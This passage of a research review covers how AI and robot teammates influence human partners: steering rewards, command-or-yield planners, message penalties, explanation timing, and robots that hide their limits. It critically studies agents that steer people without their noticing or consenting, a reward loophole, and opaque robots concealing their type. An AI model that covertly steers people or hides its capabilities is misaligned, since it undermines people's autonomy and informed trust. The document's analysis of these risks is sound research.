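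| Reference team | Quality | Resemblance now | Resemblance ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.44** | **0.64** |

The first score is 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.44, and the second is 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.64. The steering reward is the difference, 0.20. The training program halves this and adds the resulting 0.10 to the team's cooking reward. Real gains are closer to 0.01.

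If the play had moved the other way, from 0.64 to 0.44, the agent would have earned zero instead of −0.20. The researchers chose this to keep training stable. In principle it leaves a loophole, because a team that repeatedly slips and recovers would collect 0.20 for each recovery. The low weight on the bonus presumably makes this worth little compared with a soup.

The word "steering" also slightly overstates what the formula rewards, because the network takes everyone's moves as input, including the agent's own. The agent can raise the score either by getting its teammates to play differently or by playing more like a member of a strong team itself while they play as before, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

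During this stage, the agent plays with members of the five teams, whose policies are frozen. The researchers train a separate agent for each position in the kitchen, then train a final agent to imitate them all. Only this final agent plays with people. It no longer receives a steering reward, but it still uses the network's summary of recent play to choose its moves.

In simulation, the method did best where points were hardest to earn. It beat MEP, the strongest comparison method Sheng and Paleja report for Pipeline, by about 17% with either two or three cooks. In a two-cook kitchen where an onion supply sits close to a pot, agents trained only with copies of themselves scored slightly higher. With language-model partners prompted to act agreeable, extraverted or neurotic, the method averaged 186.9 points, against 158.6 for the next-best method.

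### The study with 30 people

Ten of the 30 participants played alone with a machine teammate. The other 20 formed ten pairs, and each pair played with one machine, which the researchers believe had not been done before in this kitchen. Everyone played nine games of 400 steps, one for each combination of three layouts and three machine partners: the new agent, MEP, and GAMMA, which learns from a generated variety of partners. The order of the partners was random, but the order of the layouts was the same for everyone.

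Participants knew the rules and the goal but nothing about how the machines worked. They weren't allowed to talk, even to the other person. The game moved forward only when every player had chosen an action, so the machine couldn't win by being quick.

| Setting | Influence-Based Team Steering | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

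The researchers report statistically significant leads in these two of the six settings. The corrected p-values were 0.039 and 0.0039 for one person in Pipeline, and 0.035 for both comparisons with two people. In training, a finished soup earned 34 points, including small bonuses for loading the pot and picking up the soup. If the study's scores work the same way, the new agent's lead in Pipeline is about one extra soup per game over MEP and a little over two over GAMMA.

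That is a real improvement, but it comes from small groups. Strangely, two people in Pipeline saw no significant gain, even though the influence reward was meant to solve the three-cook version of Pipeline. The researchers concede that their agents still do worse there than the hand-written passing routine. On the questionnaires, people generally rated the new agent well compared with the other machines but trusted their human teammates more.

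The study also does not show whether the agent steered anybody. The main outcome was the team's score, and an agent that was only better at adapting to people could have produced the same scores. The study had no equivalent of Hong and colleagues' immovable cook to distinguish steering from adapting.

### Where the person appears in the objective

All these methods contain some representation of the person, so it's worth asking what it does there.

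| Method | What the machine maximizes | How the person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Follower model | Its own reward | A reward function that predicts their reply |
| Latent strategy (Xie and colleagues) | Its own reward over many encounters | A few numbers that predict what the machine will experience |
| Offline learning (Hong and colleagues) | Team score under the new rules | Recorded reactions and, in one version, an estimate of recent play |
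| Influence-Based Team Steering | Team score plus bonuses for follow-up and for resembling strong teams | Simulated teammates in training, recent moves in play |

None of them has a term for whether the person notices the influence, agrees with it or objects to it.

Noticing matters most in the case of the distracted driver, because a driver who hasn't seen the car merging won't make room for it. But the plan's score doesn't depend on whether the driver realizes that the car is trying to slow them down.

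In Sheng and Paleja's first stage, the agent gets the same influence reward when a teammate follows up, whether the teammate likes the idea or has no other sensible move left. In the version with blocked onions, the partner's switch to tomatoes earns the agent the same reward whether the partner has worked out that tomatoes are worth more or has just given up on getting past.

The machine responds to a person's objections only when they lower its score. This gives teammates some protection, because steering a person who keeps resisting loses points, and a machine with a decent model of the person will stop. But objecting has no effect if the person goes along anyway, since no points are lost. In the driving game, where the person and the machine don't share a payoff, even this protection is weaker.

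Designers can add such a term. The joystick robot described earlier was penalized for going after a different bottle from the person's. That works when the robot's actions visibly conflict with what the person wants. It would do little in the case of the plate on the counter, where the person's goal changes before any conflict appears.

Sheng and Paleja warn that an agent like theirs could push people into patterns that are efficient but unwelcome, and they recommend testing with data on people's preferences before deployment. Those tests would check the finished agent but leave its training objective unchanged.

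Adding a term for objections to this particular method would also be difficult. Participants in the study who disliked how things were going could express it only by playing differently. The network that classifies their play has to divide its probability among five reference teams, none of which includes anyone refusing to go along. It would represent a person who was deliberately refusing as a mixture of the five, most likely one that leans toward the weaker teams, and the agent is trained to move play away from those.

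## How a machine decides whether to speak, act or give way

The steering agents described so far could only choose among moves. A machine that can also talk has to choose between speaking, moving and letting the person have their way. Nikolaidis and colleagues wrote planning software that makes this choice for the table robot at every step. When the robot and the person turn the table in opposite directions, the robot can keep turning clockwise, say "Let's rotate the table clockwise," or yield by adopting the direction the person has kept to.

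### Two hidden numbers

The planner describes each person by their adaptability, as before, and their compliance, which is the chance that they switch to the robot's direction after a verbal command. The robot can't observe either number. Nikolaidis and colleagues separated the two because they expected people to respond more readily to words than to actions. If the table won't turn, a person may think the robot is malfunctioning, but a verbal command makes it clear that the robot is resisting deliberately.

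Adaptability and compliance can each take any of the five values used earlier for adaptability, so the robot's belief covers 25 combinations. The planner revises this belief after each step by the method already described. It also tracks whether the robot's last action was a turn or a command, because the chance of a switch depends on adaptability after a turn and on compliance after a command. A refused turn lowers the estimate of adaptability but leaves the estimate of compliance unchanged, as long as the starting belief treats the two as independent.

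The researchers took the starting belief from an earlier study instead of making all values equally likely. In one condition the robot held its direction, and in the other it also spoke. They estimated a person's adaptability as the number of switches divided by the number of disagreements, so someone who gave in after the fourth disagreement scored 0.25. They estimated compliance as the number of switches divided by the number of commands. Most people who heard a command switched immediately.

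The resulting planning problem is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which the robot can see some of what matters, such as the table's position, and has to estimate the rest. An exact solution would take too much computing, so the researchers used an approximate one.

When the policy was tried on simulated people, one with an adaptability of 1 switched straight away, and the robot never spoke. Another ignored the robot's turns but always followed commands, and switched when the robot spoke after two disagreements. A third refused both the turns and the command, so the robot yielded. When the robot couldn't speak, it also yielded to a person who ignored its turns, and the pair ended up with the worse position.

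### One attempt, worked through

A simplified version of the choice shows where these decisions come from. Suppose the robot can finish immediately in the worse position for 15 points, or make one attempt to change the person's direction. The attempt takes a step. If the person switches, the better position is worth 18 points after discounting. If not, the robot yields one step late and gets 15 × 0.9 = 13.5. With *p* as the chance of a switch, the attempt is worth

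18*p* + 13.5(1 − *p*) = 13.5 + 4.5*p*,

which is more than 15 only if *p* is greater than one third.

A robot that starts by treating all five adaptability values as equally likely has an average estimate of 0.5. Turning clockwise is then worth 15.75 points, so it should try. One refusal lowers the estimate to 0.25, as calculated earlier, and a second attempt is worth only about 14.6 points, so the robot should stop pushing. Planning a longer series of attempts wouldn't help, because each refusal lowers the estimate further.

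Speaking may still be worthwhile. If the robot's estimate of compliance is 0.75, the same formula gives about 16.9 points.

| Option after one refused turn | Chance of a switch | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Turn clockwise again | 0.25 | 14.6 |
| Yield | none needed | 15 |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 0.75 | 16.9 |

Based on these numbers, the robot should have spoken at the start, but in the simulations it turned the table first. One likely reason is that the robot doesn't turn the table while it talks. If the person has just decided to go along with the robot, a command wastes a step in which the table could have moved.

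How soon a robot should stop giving commands to someone who refuses them depends on how its designer assumes compliance varies between people, as well as on the average rate. An estimate of 0.75 could mean that three in four people always follow commands and the rest never do. One refusal then identifies the person as someone who never will, and the robot should yield. The same estimate could also mean that each person has a 75% chance of following any given command. A refusal then gives no information about the person, speaking is still worth 16.9 points, and the robot should ask again, however often the person has already refused.

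The robot's choice also depends on the scores. If the worse position earned 10 points instead of 15, an attempt would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a switch was greater than one in nine. A robot with the same starting belief would then push four times before yielding, instead of once. The reward function contains only the points for the two positions, so the robot yields when holding out would lose too many points. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe yielding as a way to keep the person's trust, but in their model that is only a hoped-for side effect.

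### The price of a message

In the table planner, the only penalty for a message is the step it takes. A human teammate also has to attend to the message, which can hurt the team's performance. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers in a version of Overcooked with a teammate built on a language model. Teams did worse when both sides could send messages than when only one side or neither could. Most participants felt that communicating added to their burden.

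Many planners therefore penalize speech, most simply by subtracting a penalty from the team's reward for every message. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (2023) does this for a software coach that watches a team and decides whether to step in. In the table example, a penalty of 2 points would lower the value of speaking from 16.9 to 14.9, so the robot would yield without speaking after a refused turn.

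Penalizing the robot for messages but not for pushing makes it more likely to steer its teammate, even though the penalty is meant to spare that person interruptions. Before any refusal, pushing is worth 15.75 points and speaking 16.9. A penalty of 1.2 points per message lowers the value of speaking to about 15.7, so the robot does better by silently turning the table.

Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, let the price depend on timing. In their kitchen, a person makes sandwiches while a robot arm pours juice into four cups, and the two can't work at the same spot at once. The robot can announce where it is going, ask "Where are you going?" or tell the person where to make the next sandwich. Their planner, CommPlan, charges the most for a message that closely follows another. With *t* as the number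 of seconds since the last message, up to three, the cost is

15^(1 − *t*/3).

The penalty is 15 points immediately, about 6.1 after one second, 2.5 after two, and 1 from the third second on. The designers set these values by hand to suit the size of the task reward. They also suggest that a robot working with people as equals could be penalized more for commands than for suggestions, which would favor politeness.

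CommPlan assumes that compliance depends on the message and the moment. A command to make a sandwich can change the person's behavior only when they are at the pantry, because elsewhere they have no ingredients. After an announcement, the planner assumes that the person will probably avoid the spot the robot named. To make announcements reliable, the planner loses points if the robot doesn't do what it announced and gains some if it does. The researchers learned how people move around the kitchen from recordings of three people, but they had to enter the effects of messages by hand because data on how people react to a talking robot are hard to collect.

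Fifteen people worked with the robot under three policies. The score was a running penalty for time and collisions, so closer to zero was better. CommPlan averaged −236, a robot that never spoke averaged −292, and a robot that followed hand-written rules about when to speak averaged −312. The rule-based robot sent almost as many messages as CommPlan, 4.4 per task against 5.4, so CommPlan's advantage apparently came from choosing the right moments to speak. People's ratings of the three robots didn't differ significantly, and CommPlan sometimes sent repetitive messages. Its messages settled who would go where, and the study didn't test whether the robot could persuade people to give up a strategy they preferred.

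Che and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each signal but assume its effect on the person fades with time. Their robot crosses paths with a person wearing a vibrating device, which it can use to signal that it will let the person pass or that it will go first. Every half second, the planner finds the best movement for each possible signal, including none, and carries out the best combination. It scores each combination on the robot's progress, the person's effort and the risk of collision, then subtracts the penalty if there is a signal, because too many signals would distract or annoy the person.

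The fading works as follows. If both intentions start out equally likely, the person's confidence in the signaled one after *t* seconds is

(*A*e^(−*t*/*M*) + 1) / (*A*e^(−*t*/*M*) + 2),

where *A* sets how strong the signal is at first and *M* how slowly it fades. With *A* = 8, an illustrative value, confidence is 0.9 at the moment of the signal and about 0.8 after *M* seconds. After three times as long it is under 0.6, on its way back to 0.5. The planner assumes that people act on this belief, so someone who is 80% sure that the robot will wait goes first 80% of the time. It also counts the robot's movements as evidence. Slowing down therefore does some of the work of a signal, and it incurs no message charge.

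Both planners can send an occasional reminder as time passes, CommPlan because the penalty for sending one falls and Che and colleagues' planner because a reminder becomes more useful.

AI assistants that do office work face a similar problem when deciding whether to ask a question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts the questions an assistant asks and adds two penalties, one for the effort of reading each question and one for how avoidable it was. A question that scores 15 out of 20 for readability gets an effort penalty of 0.25, and one that scores 4 out of 10 for value gets an avoidability penalty of 0.6. A single weight sets how much task reward the user would give up to lower this total by one.

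These formulas assume that some moments are better than others, so someone has to judge which ones are. Benchmarks for AI agents that join group chats usually mark a single correct moment to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) uses the judgments of people who were in the conversation, accepts several moments as suitable, and treats their lasting disagreements as real variation.

### Teammates that write their own messages

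Nikolaidis and colleagues wrote each of the robot's sentences in advance, and CommPlan chose from a short list, but teammates built on language models compose their own messages. Typically, software converts the state of the game into text and prompts the model for its next action or message. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026), which puts teams of AI cooks in an Overcooked-style game, uses one prompt for choosing the next job and another for chat during play. The chat prompt contains snapshots of the kitchen, a record of each cook's recent moves, and instructions to look for stalls, detours and repeated patterns, so the model can base its suggestions on what a teammate has visibly been doing.

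An agent may also make a suggestion because it can't do something itself. In an example from *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), an AI cook called Bob works out that the recipe starts with a bell pepper and that he can't reach the dispenser. He asks his AI partner, Alice, to get a pepper and put it on the counter.

These agents often follow a written instruction about communication, whereas CommPlan uses a numerical penalty. The prompt in *MECoBench* (2026) tells the agent to send a message if it helps the task and to stay silent if it would be "redundant, speculative, or misleading". The one in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) tells the agent to answer its partner's question and then add exactly one short follow-up, such as where an item is or who will fetch it. Most of these follow-ups are state-conveying statements, not suggestions. Instructions are easy to write, but they leave the model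 to judge what counts as helpful, and nobody can tell from them how much it will interrupt.

Designers also have to decide whether talking takes time. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) compares two arrangements. In one, an agent that sends a message gives up its move for that turn. In the other, every reply contains a move and may also include a message. The second arrangement means the agent no longer has to choose between speaking and acting, but a human partner would still have to spend time reading the message.

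Delay is a bigger obstacle with people, who don't wait for the model to finish reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, found that small models responded quickly but earned almost no points in real-time Overcooked, while many of the better models were too slow. In their system, a language model monitors the game, records what it infers about the partner's habits and revises a set of guidelines. Another step turns these into code that adjusts a simple rule-based controller, which keeps cooking while the model reasons. The agent outperformed other language-model agents when playing with people, but the model's reasoning is used to guide its actions, not to write messages to its partner.

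When language models advise people, they tend to give orders. *DigitalCoach* (2026) compared human and AI coaches who helped learners use software. Directives made up 63% of what the AI coaches said, against 37% for the human coaches. Only 14% of the AI coaches' contributions gave information. The AI coaches were also wordier, and one kept telling a learner to click a button that didn't exist. A teammate built on the same models could easily have the same habit, although a coach, unlike a teammate, has no share of the work. In the table planner's terms, such a coach acts as if compliance were always high and a refusal carried no information.

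Combining the two approaches might help. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), a language model interprets what people say as evidence, and an explicit planner decides who should do what. A planner like the table robot's could use evidence of this kind. At present, if a person won't turn clockwise because there's a step behind them, the planner only lowers its estimate of their adaptability. If it could take the reason into account, it might rate the counterclockwise turn as better.

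### Commands, claims and reasons

In a later experiment, the table robot HERB could use a third kind of sentence besides its command and its claim to know the best way. By saying "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera", it stated a fact about itself and left the person to work out which way to turn.

Unlike a command, a claim to know best doesn't specify a direction, so it can't directly make someone switch. The planner instead assumes that the claim makes the person more adaptable, so the robot's next turn is more likely to succeed. To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers had people do the task twice. In the second round, the robot opened with the claim and then pushed for the opposite of the direction the pair had settled on in the first. Most people became fully adaptable, but some who had held out in the first round still did. Since everyone heard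 the claim in the second round, practice may account for part of the change.

A claim is also slower, because the robot has to speak and then turn. In the simplified example, its value is 0.9 × (13.5 + 4.5*p*), where *p* is now the chance of a switch after the claim. That exceeds 15 only if *p* is above about 0.7, compared with one third for a command. The bare claim also made some real participants suspicious, and more people switched when the robot mentioned its camera.

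Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people had no way to verify that the robot knew best, and may have found the remark unhelpful or even offensive. The camera sentence is hard to verify too, but a person can at least judge whether it makes sense. They can also argue with it, for example by pointing out that they can see the door and will call out directions. However, the planner can use such a sentence only if someone writes it. Its reward function assigns 20 points to one position and 15 to the other, with no record of why. Turning such numbers into a reason is a hard problem, as the researchers acknowledge.

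### Choosing a reason for someone with a mistaken view

A machine can more easily decide whether to speak, act or give way if it models what the person believes. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) gives the example of a robot that fetches a cup while a person gets a drink. Coffee has to go in the mug and orange juice in the glass, but the person may think that any cup will do. The robot can wait for the person to choose a drink and then fetch the matching cup, so the mistake has no effect. If it has to fetch the cup first, it can explain the rule, or say that it is assuming coffee and bring the mug. If the person knows the rule but the robot doesn't know which drink they've picked, it can ask. The best response depends on who lacks information and who has to move first.

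*Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) applies a similar idea to a virtual kitchen, where the robot keeps a running estimate of both partners' mental states and explains itself when the person departs from the best plan. A robot can instead go along with what the person expects. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) describes a planner that weighs the two options by comparing how much worse the expected plan is with the effort of explaining a better one. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, spread a long explanation over the course of the task to reduce the mental load. The parts must be ordered carefully because some make sense only after others.

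Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, address both when to give a reason and what kind to give. In their game, a person searches a maze for treasure while drones scan it and recommend a route. When new readings change the recommendation, the person may be confused. The software compares the new route with the last one it recommended, which it assumes the person still expects. It measures how much the routes differ in expected reward and in the squares they cross, giving nearby squares more weight. If the difference exceeds a threshold that the designers set, the software gives a reason.

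Ten graduate students watched recorded games and rated how useful a reason would be at various points. Reasons timed in this way averaged 4.16 out of 5. Reasons given every fourth turn, which meant the same number per game, averaged 2.74, and reasons given every turn averaged 2.34.

The researchers then tested four kinds of reason, all of which compare the new route with the old one:

| | About the near future | About the whole task |
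|---|---|---|
| **Results of following the advice** | How many moves each route needs to reach a treasure | How many treasures each route should yield in total |
| **Facts about the maze** | The odds of treasure at the two destinations | A map of the odds everywhere |

Each of the 91 participants saw one kind of reason or none, so the software chose the timing but didn't fit the kind of reason to the person. Reasons about results worked best by the usual measures. People who got them followed 83% of recommendations, compared with 73% for those who got facts about the maze and 71% for those who got no reasons. They also found 8.9 pieces of treasure, compared with 7.4 and 6.3 for the other two groups.

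They also decided faster, taking 1.35 seconds per move compared with 2.06 for people who got facts. Some of that gap may come from the display, since the maps alternated between old and new odds every second and a half. But the researchers had predicted the gap because they expected facts to make people think more actively about the decision. They note that a reason about results, such as "this path finds nine treasures and that one finds seven," is easy to grasp but gives no insight into why the machine recommends a route. Giving such a reason is close to just claiming to know best.

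In this game the drones usually gave good advice, so the people who followed them most found the most treasure. A machine that chooses which reasons to give by how often people comply would learn to favor predicted results over facts. If its advice were bad, its partners would then have less information to help them notice.

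## Experiments comparing words with actions

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their planning software on 151 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant moved the table with one of three robots. One robot could only turn the table or give way. The other two could also speak. One of them could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task," and the other could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise." The researchers counted how many participants gave up their own direction for the robot's.

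With the silent robot, 60% of participants switched, compared with 79% with the robot that claimed to know best and 100% with the robot that gave a command. The command's lead over each of the other two was statistically significant, but the claim's lead over silence was not, so it may be due to chance. Some people might still refuse a command, even though no one in this group did. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 50 people worked with the commanding robot, and a group of 50 would contain no refusers about one time in 13 even if 5% of people would refuse.

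The two talking robots could also push, and anyone who switched after a single disagreement never heard them speak. The experiment had no robot that only talked, so it measures what speech adds to pushing. The 60% figure also depends on how long the silent robot held out. It gave way once it estimated that a person was unlikely to switch, and some of those people might have switched if it had continued.

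After the task, participants also rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a gap of half a point or more. The data ruled out such a gap between the commanding robot and the silent one, but not between the silent robot and the one that claimed to know best. The researchers concluded that the robot that claimed to know best had failed to keep people's trust. That goes a little further than the test allows, because ratings can also fail an equivalence test when they vary too much to tell. The written comments do suggest some suspicion. One participant wrote "he thinks that he knows better than me" and another "maybe he was programmed to oppose me." People who had heard the command mostly looked for a good reason behind it, although one thought that the robot "wanted to be in control."

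The researchers suspected that "I think" made the robot sound unsure, so they ran a follow-up with 52 people in which it said "I know the best way of doing the task." In the follow-up, 90% switched, compared with 79% in the first study, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Trust ratings were about the same. Because the researchers reused the first study's data for the comparison, participants weren't randomly assigned to hear one wording or the other. Several people still doubted the robot, including one who wrote that it "was wrong, which made me not trust it."

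The experiment probably understates the effect of the robot's actions, because participants clicked through videos instead of carrying a real table and feeling the robot push. It may also overstate the effect of commands, since complying took one click and participants had no physical reason to refuse, such as a step behind them or a sore shoulder.

### Hints against pointers

Nakahashi and Yamada had 100 people in Japan play a maze game in which they chased targets with three kinds of agent. The hinting agent steered people through its own actions, the pointing agent showed them which target to chase, and the supportive agent only adapted to them. Everyone played five mazes with each agent, in random order, plus two dummy rounds that checked whether they had understood the instructions. In some mazes, the two passages had similar lengths. In others, the shorter passage had an escape route,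 which made the closer target the worse choice.

After each set of five, participants answered four questions on a seven-point scale. The important one was "Did you feel that you had the initiative when working with this agent?" Nakahashi and Yamada report that the hinting agent got people to catch the better target while letting them feel they were still making their own decisions.

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to comparing open guidance with steering in the same task, but its explicit agent was at a disadvantage. The hinting agent started out uncertain which target the person wanted and updated its estimate as they moved. The pointing agent assumed the person was already going for the marked target and never revised that assumption, so it kept heading there even when the person ignored the pointer. Some of the lost initiative may come from that rigidity, and a pointer might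 have felt better with a more flexible partner.

The rules also strengthened the hint. Neither player could turn back, a restriction the researchers added partly to make guidance more effective, so an agent that took the upper detour had committed itself. The same move would be less informative in a task where the agent could turn back. The study measured autonomy with only one question about a feeling, and participants had no way of checking whether the agent's target was the better one.

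*(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison with advice software. Its 643 participants estimated the prices of 30 New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. "Implicit" has a different meaning here because the software does no part of the job. It picks pairs of apartments that the person has ranked differently from most people and asks for another look without saying why.

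| How people reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed, out of all 30 | Estimates changed, out of those shown | Average gain in accuracy per apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no help | 29% | 29% | $7,600 |
| One at a time, with the software's price | 67% | 67% | $104,900 |
| Random pairs | 29% | 44% | $400 |
| Pairs that the software chose | 39% | 69% | $33,100 |
| Chosen pairs, plus a notice that most people rank them the other way | 43% | 74% | $28,100 |

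Explicit advice, in the form of a price from software, improved people's estimates about three times as much as looking at pairs chosen by software did, but the two aids didn't contain the same information. The pricing software had learned from real sale listings, and it gave people a number. The pair-choosing software had learned only from other people's opinions about which of two apartments cost more, and a pair doesn't show how far off an estimate is. People who reviewed pairs also saw only some of their 30 apartments again, but they changed their estimates of those apartments about as often as people who saw the price.

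The last two rows are a fairer test because their pairs come from the same software and only the notice differs. Adding the notice made no significant difference to how often people changed their minds, how accurate they became or how closely they agreed with one another. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the notice was redundant, since someone looking at two apartments side by side can often guess which one most people would call more expensive. If so, a subtle prompt can replace an open statement only where the person can infer what the statement would have said. Random pairs, which gave people nothing in particular to infer, didn't improve accuracy.

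### A signal on top of motion

Che and colleagues compared three versions of a wheeled robot that crossed paths with people in an 8-by-10-meter room. The first only avoided collisions. The second also predicted how people would react to its movements and chose its speed and direction accordingly. The third could also signal through the vibrating device, with one long vibration if it planned to go first and three short ones if it would let the person pass.

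Twelve people did 20 crossings with each robot while trying to remember and answer arithmetic questions, which kept them from just staring at the robot. The first ten crossings with each robot were practice, and after each one the researchers revealed what the robot had intended.

| | Motion and signal | Motion only | Avoiding collisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person went first when the robot meant to yield | 94% | 72% | 33% |
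| Person went first when the robot meant to go first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Distance walked when the robot meant to yield | 6.42 m | 6.62 m | 6.79 m |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.58 | 4.58 | 3.33 |

When the robot meant to yield, its motion alone got most people to go ahead. It slowed down early because its planner predicted that they would respond this way. Adding the signal raised the share further, but the researchers report a significant difference only between the basic robot and the other two. When the robot meant to go first and used motion alone, half of the people walked in front of it, and adding the signal made a significant difference. This is probably because a robot can show that it is yielding by braking, but a robot that means to go first just keeps driving, as does one that hasn't noticed anyone.

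How well the motion worked also depended on the walker. Bold participants cut in front of the robot, saw it slow down, and learned to interpret its motion. Timid ones kept their distance, so the robot sometimes didn't wait for them, and they missed the evidence that would have made them less timid.

All three differences in trust were significant, but each rating was a single answer given after the participant had met all three robots, and the researchers call the measure exploratory. Adding the signal to motion did not produce a statistically significant gain in walking distance. Unlike the table robot's command, the signal is a state-conveying statement that tells the person what the robot is about to do. Participants also had no preferred way of crossing for the robot to change. The experiment therefore supports adding words or signals when a movement could mean two things, but it doesn't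 show that signals are better than movements at getting someone to abandon a plan.

### Robots that keep their limits to themselves

In the crossing study, people did better the more they knew about the robot, but Sagheb and colleagues found two tasks where people did worse when they knew more. Their experiments compared transparent and opaque versions of "capable" and "confused" robots. None of the robots spoke, and the versions differed in how they moved, so the experiments tested disclosure through motion. They don't show what effect a spoken sentence would have had.

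In the first experiment, people shared control of a simulated car with a software driver. At each step the person clicked an action, the software chose its own, and the car moved according to the sum of the two. Each drive lasted three steps and involved passing another car, turning or parking. The researchers analyzed 30 of the 44 participants, excluding those who failed a comprehension check or didn't finish. Each of the 30 did 12 drives. Scores were significantly higher with the opaque driver than with the other driver, both overall and in passing and turning separately. Average preference for the two drivers didn't differ significantly. Most people were close to indifferent, so the average wasn't hiding a split between people who loved the opaque driver and people who hated it.

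In the second experiment, 13 people built block towers with a real robot arm, which could lift only the small blocks when it was the confused type. Each person built eight towers of six blocks, earning a small bonus for good ones, and after each tower they guessed which type of arm they had worked with. They guessed correctly 75% of the time with the transparent arm and 48% of the time with the opaque arm, which is no better than chance. They still scored significantly higher with the opaque arm, and again they liked the two about equally.

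The scoring explains much of this. The pair gained 0.5 points whenever the person and the arm chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they chose different ones. A tall block added only 0.1. One mismatch therefore left the pair a full point worse off than a match, while a tower made entirely of tall blocks gained 0.6, so a predictable arm had an advantage. The opaque arm picked the same block whatever its type, which must have been a small one, and a person could learn to match it without considering what it could lift. The transparent arm's choices depended on its type, so the person had to work out the type first and lost points while doing so.

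The opaque robot was also better equipped to earn points, because it followed the policy that the researchers' software had calculated to be best for the task. The transparent robot's policy included an extra reward for revealing moves, so it would give up some task score to be understood. Sagheb and colleagues chose short tasks in which their calculations had already favored opacity, and the experiments confirm that real people behave enough like the calculations for the prediction to hold. The result is useful, partly because transparency is so well regarded, but it comes from conditions chosen to favor it.

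Speaking would probably have changed the outcome. If the arm had said "I can only lift the small blocks" before the first move, the person would have known its type without the pair losing a match. A capable arm that announced its ability could have gone for tall blocks from the start. The extra 0.1 per block is so small that the team might not have scored much more, but in a game where choosing the right block mattered more, speaking could have both informed the person and raised the score.

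### Switching messages on and off

In the experiments described so far, only the machine could send messages. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) let both sides send them. It studied repeated games, in which two players whose interests only partly agree face the same choice many times. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, and Chicken, where each player wants the other to back down but both lose heavily if neither does. The messages were "cheap talk," meaning that sending them had no direct effect on payoffs and committed nobody to anything.

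The machine player, S#, chooses among a set of ready-made strategies and can describe the one it is following. It picks its messages from a fixed list of 19, which includes proposals, threats and praise. Without messages, S# is identical to an older algorithm called S++, so comparing the two isolates the effect of messages better than most of these studies do. In the last of three experiments, 66 people played against one another and against S# through a computer that hid who their partner was. Neither human pairs nor pairs of a person and S# cooperated very often without messages, but both cooperated about twice as often with them, and many people then couldn't tell S# from a human player. In a longer game about dividing up a set of blocks, messages also substantially raised what S# earned with human partners.

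S# and its partner don't share a payoff, so the result is harder to apply to teammates who do. S# used more threats and insults than people did, and threats make little sense between partners who win or lose together. The human player could also make proposals, and S# favored strategies that fitted the latest one. Crandall and colleagues can therefore conclude that two-way communication helps, but not how much of the improvement came from S#'s messages and how much from its use of the human's proposals.

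In the burger-making experiment mentioned earlier, by contrast, teams with a teammate built on a language model did worse with a two-way channel than without one. The kitchen ran in real time and both partners had the same payoff, so they had less to negotiate and less time to do it.

An AI teammate may also be too slow to give timely advice. In 2025 tests by Zhang and colleagues, many of the better language models were too slow for real-time cooking, and every model scored lower than a simple rule-based program. Those agents only had to cook, but one that also had to write advice would face the same delay, and its suggestion about a soup could arrive after the soup had been served.

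Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, compared two explicit channels in a setting with even more time pressure. They added a voice and blinking drawer lights to a hospital crash cart, which holds emergency drugs and equipment, and tested it in training sessions where clinicians treated a robotic mannequin for cardiac arrest. Hidden operators controlled the cart. For one group, the cart asked "Which item are you searching for?" and then named a drawer. For another, the light on the right drawer blinked. A third group used an ordinary cart.

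The cart's lights signal to people but don't steer them, so the study doesn't test implicit influence. It is useful mainly for its data on how much work speech demands of the listener. Clinicians reported less effort with the talking cart. The researchers also report lower mental demand, but that difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). The evidence is weak. Of the 115 people recruited, only 45 filled in the workload survey, and only 11 of those had used the cart with lights. An overall test across all the workload measures was not significant. The 45 also came from only 12 sessions, and people who shared a session, whether chaotic or smooth, were counted as independent data points.

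### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how long the partners have together. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues varied the number of steps in a task and the speed at which a simulated person learned from the robot's movements. The shorter the task and the slower the learner, the more often the best policy was to hide the robot's type. Even when the simulated person learned as fast as possible, hiding was sometimes best if the task lasted only a few steps. A robot that reveals something by moving has to use some of its moves to do so, and the benefit comes later, when the person chooses better moves. A three-step drive leaves almost no time for that benefit.

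This argument applies much less to words. The table robot's command takes one step, and the person understands it immediately. Speech helped in the table task, even though that task was also short. This doesn't really contradict the opaque-robot experiments. A short interaction leaves little time to make up for the steps a machine spends showing a person what to do, but a machine that can tell them mostly avoids this problem.

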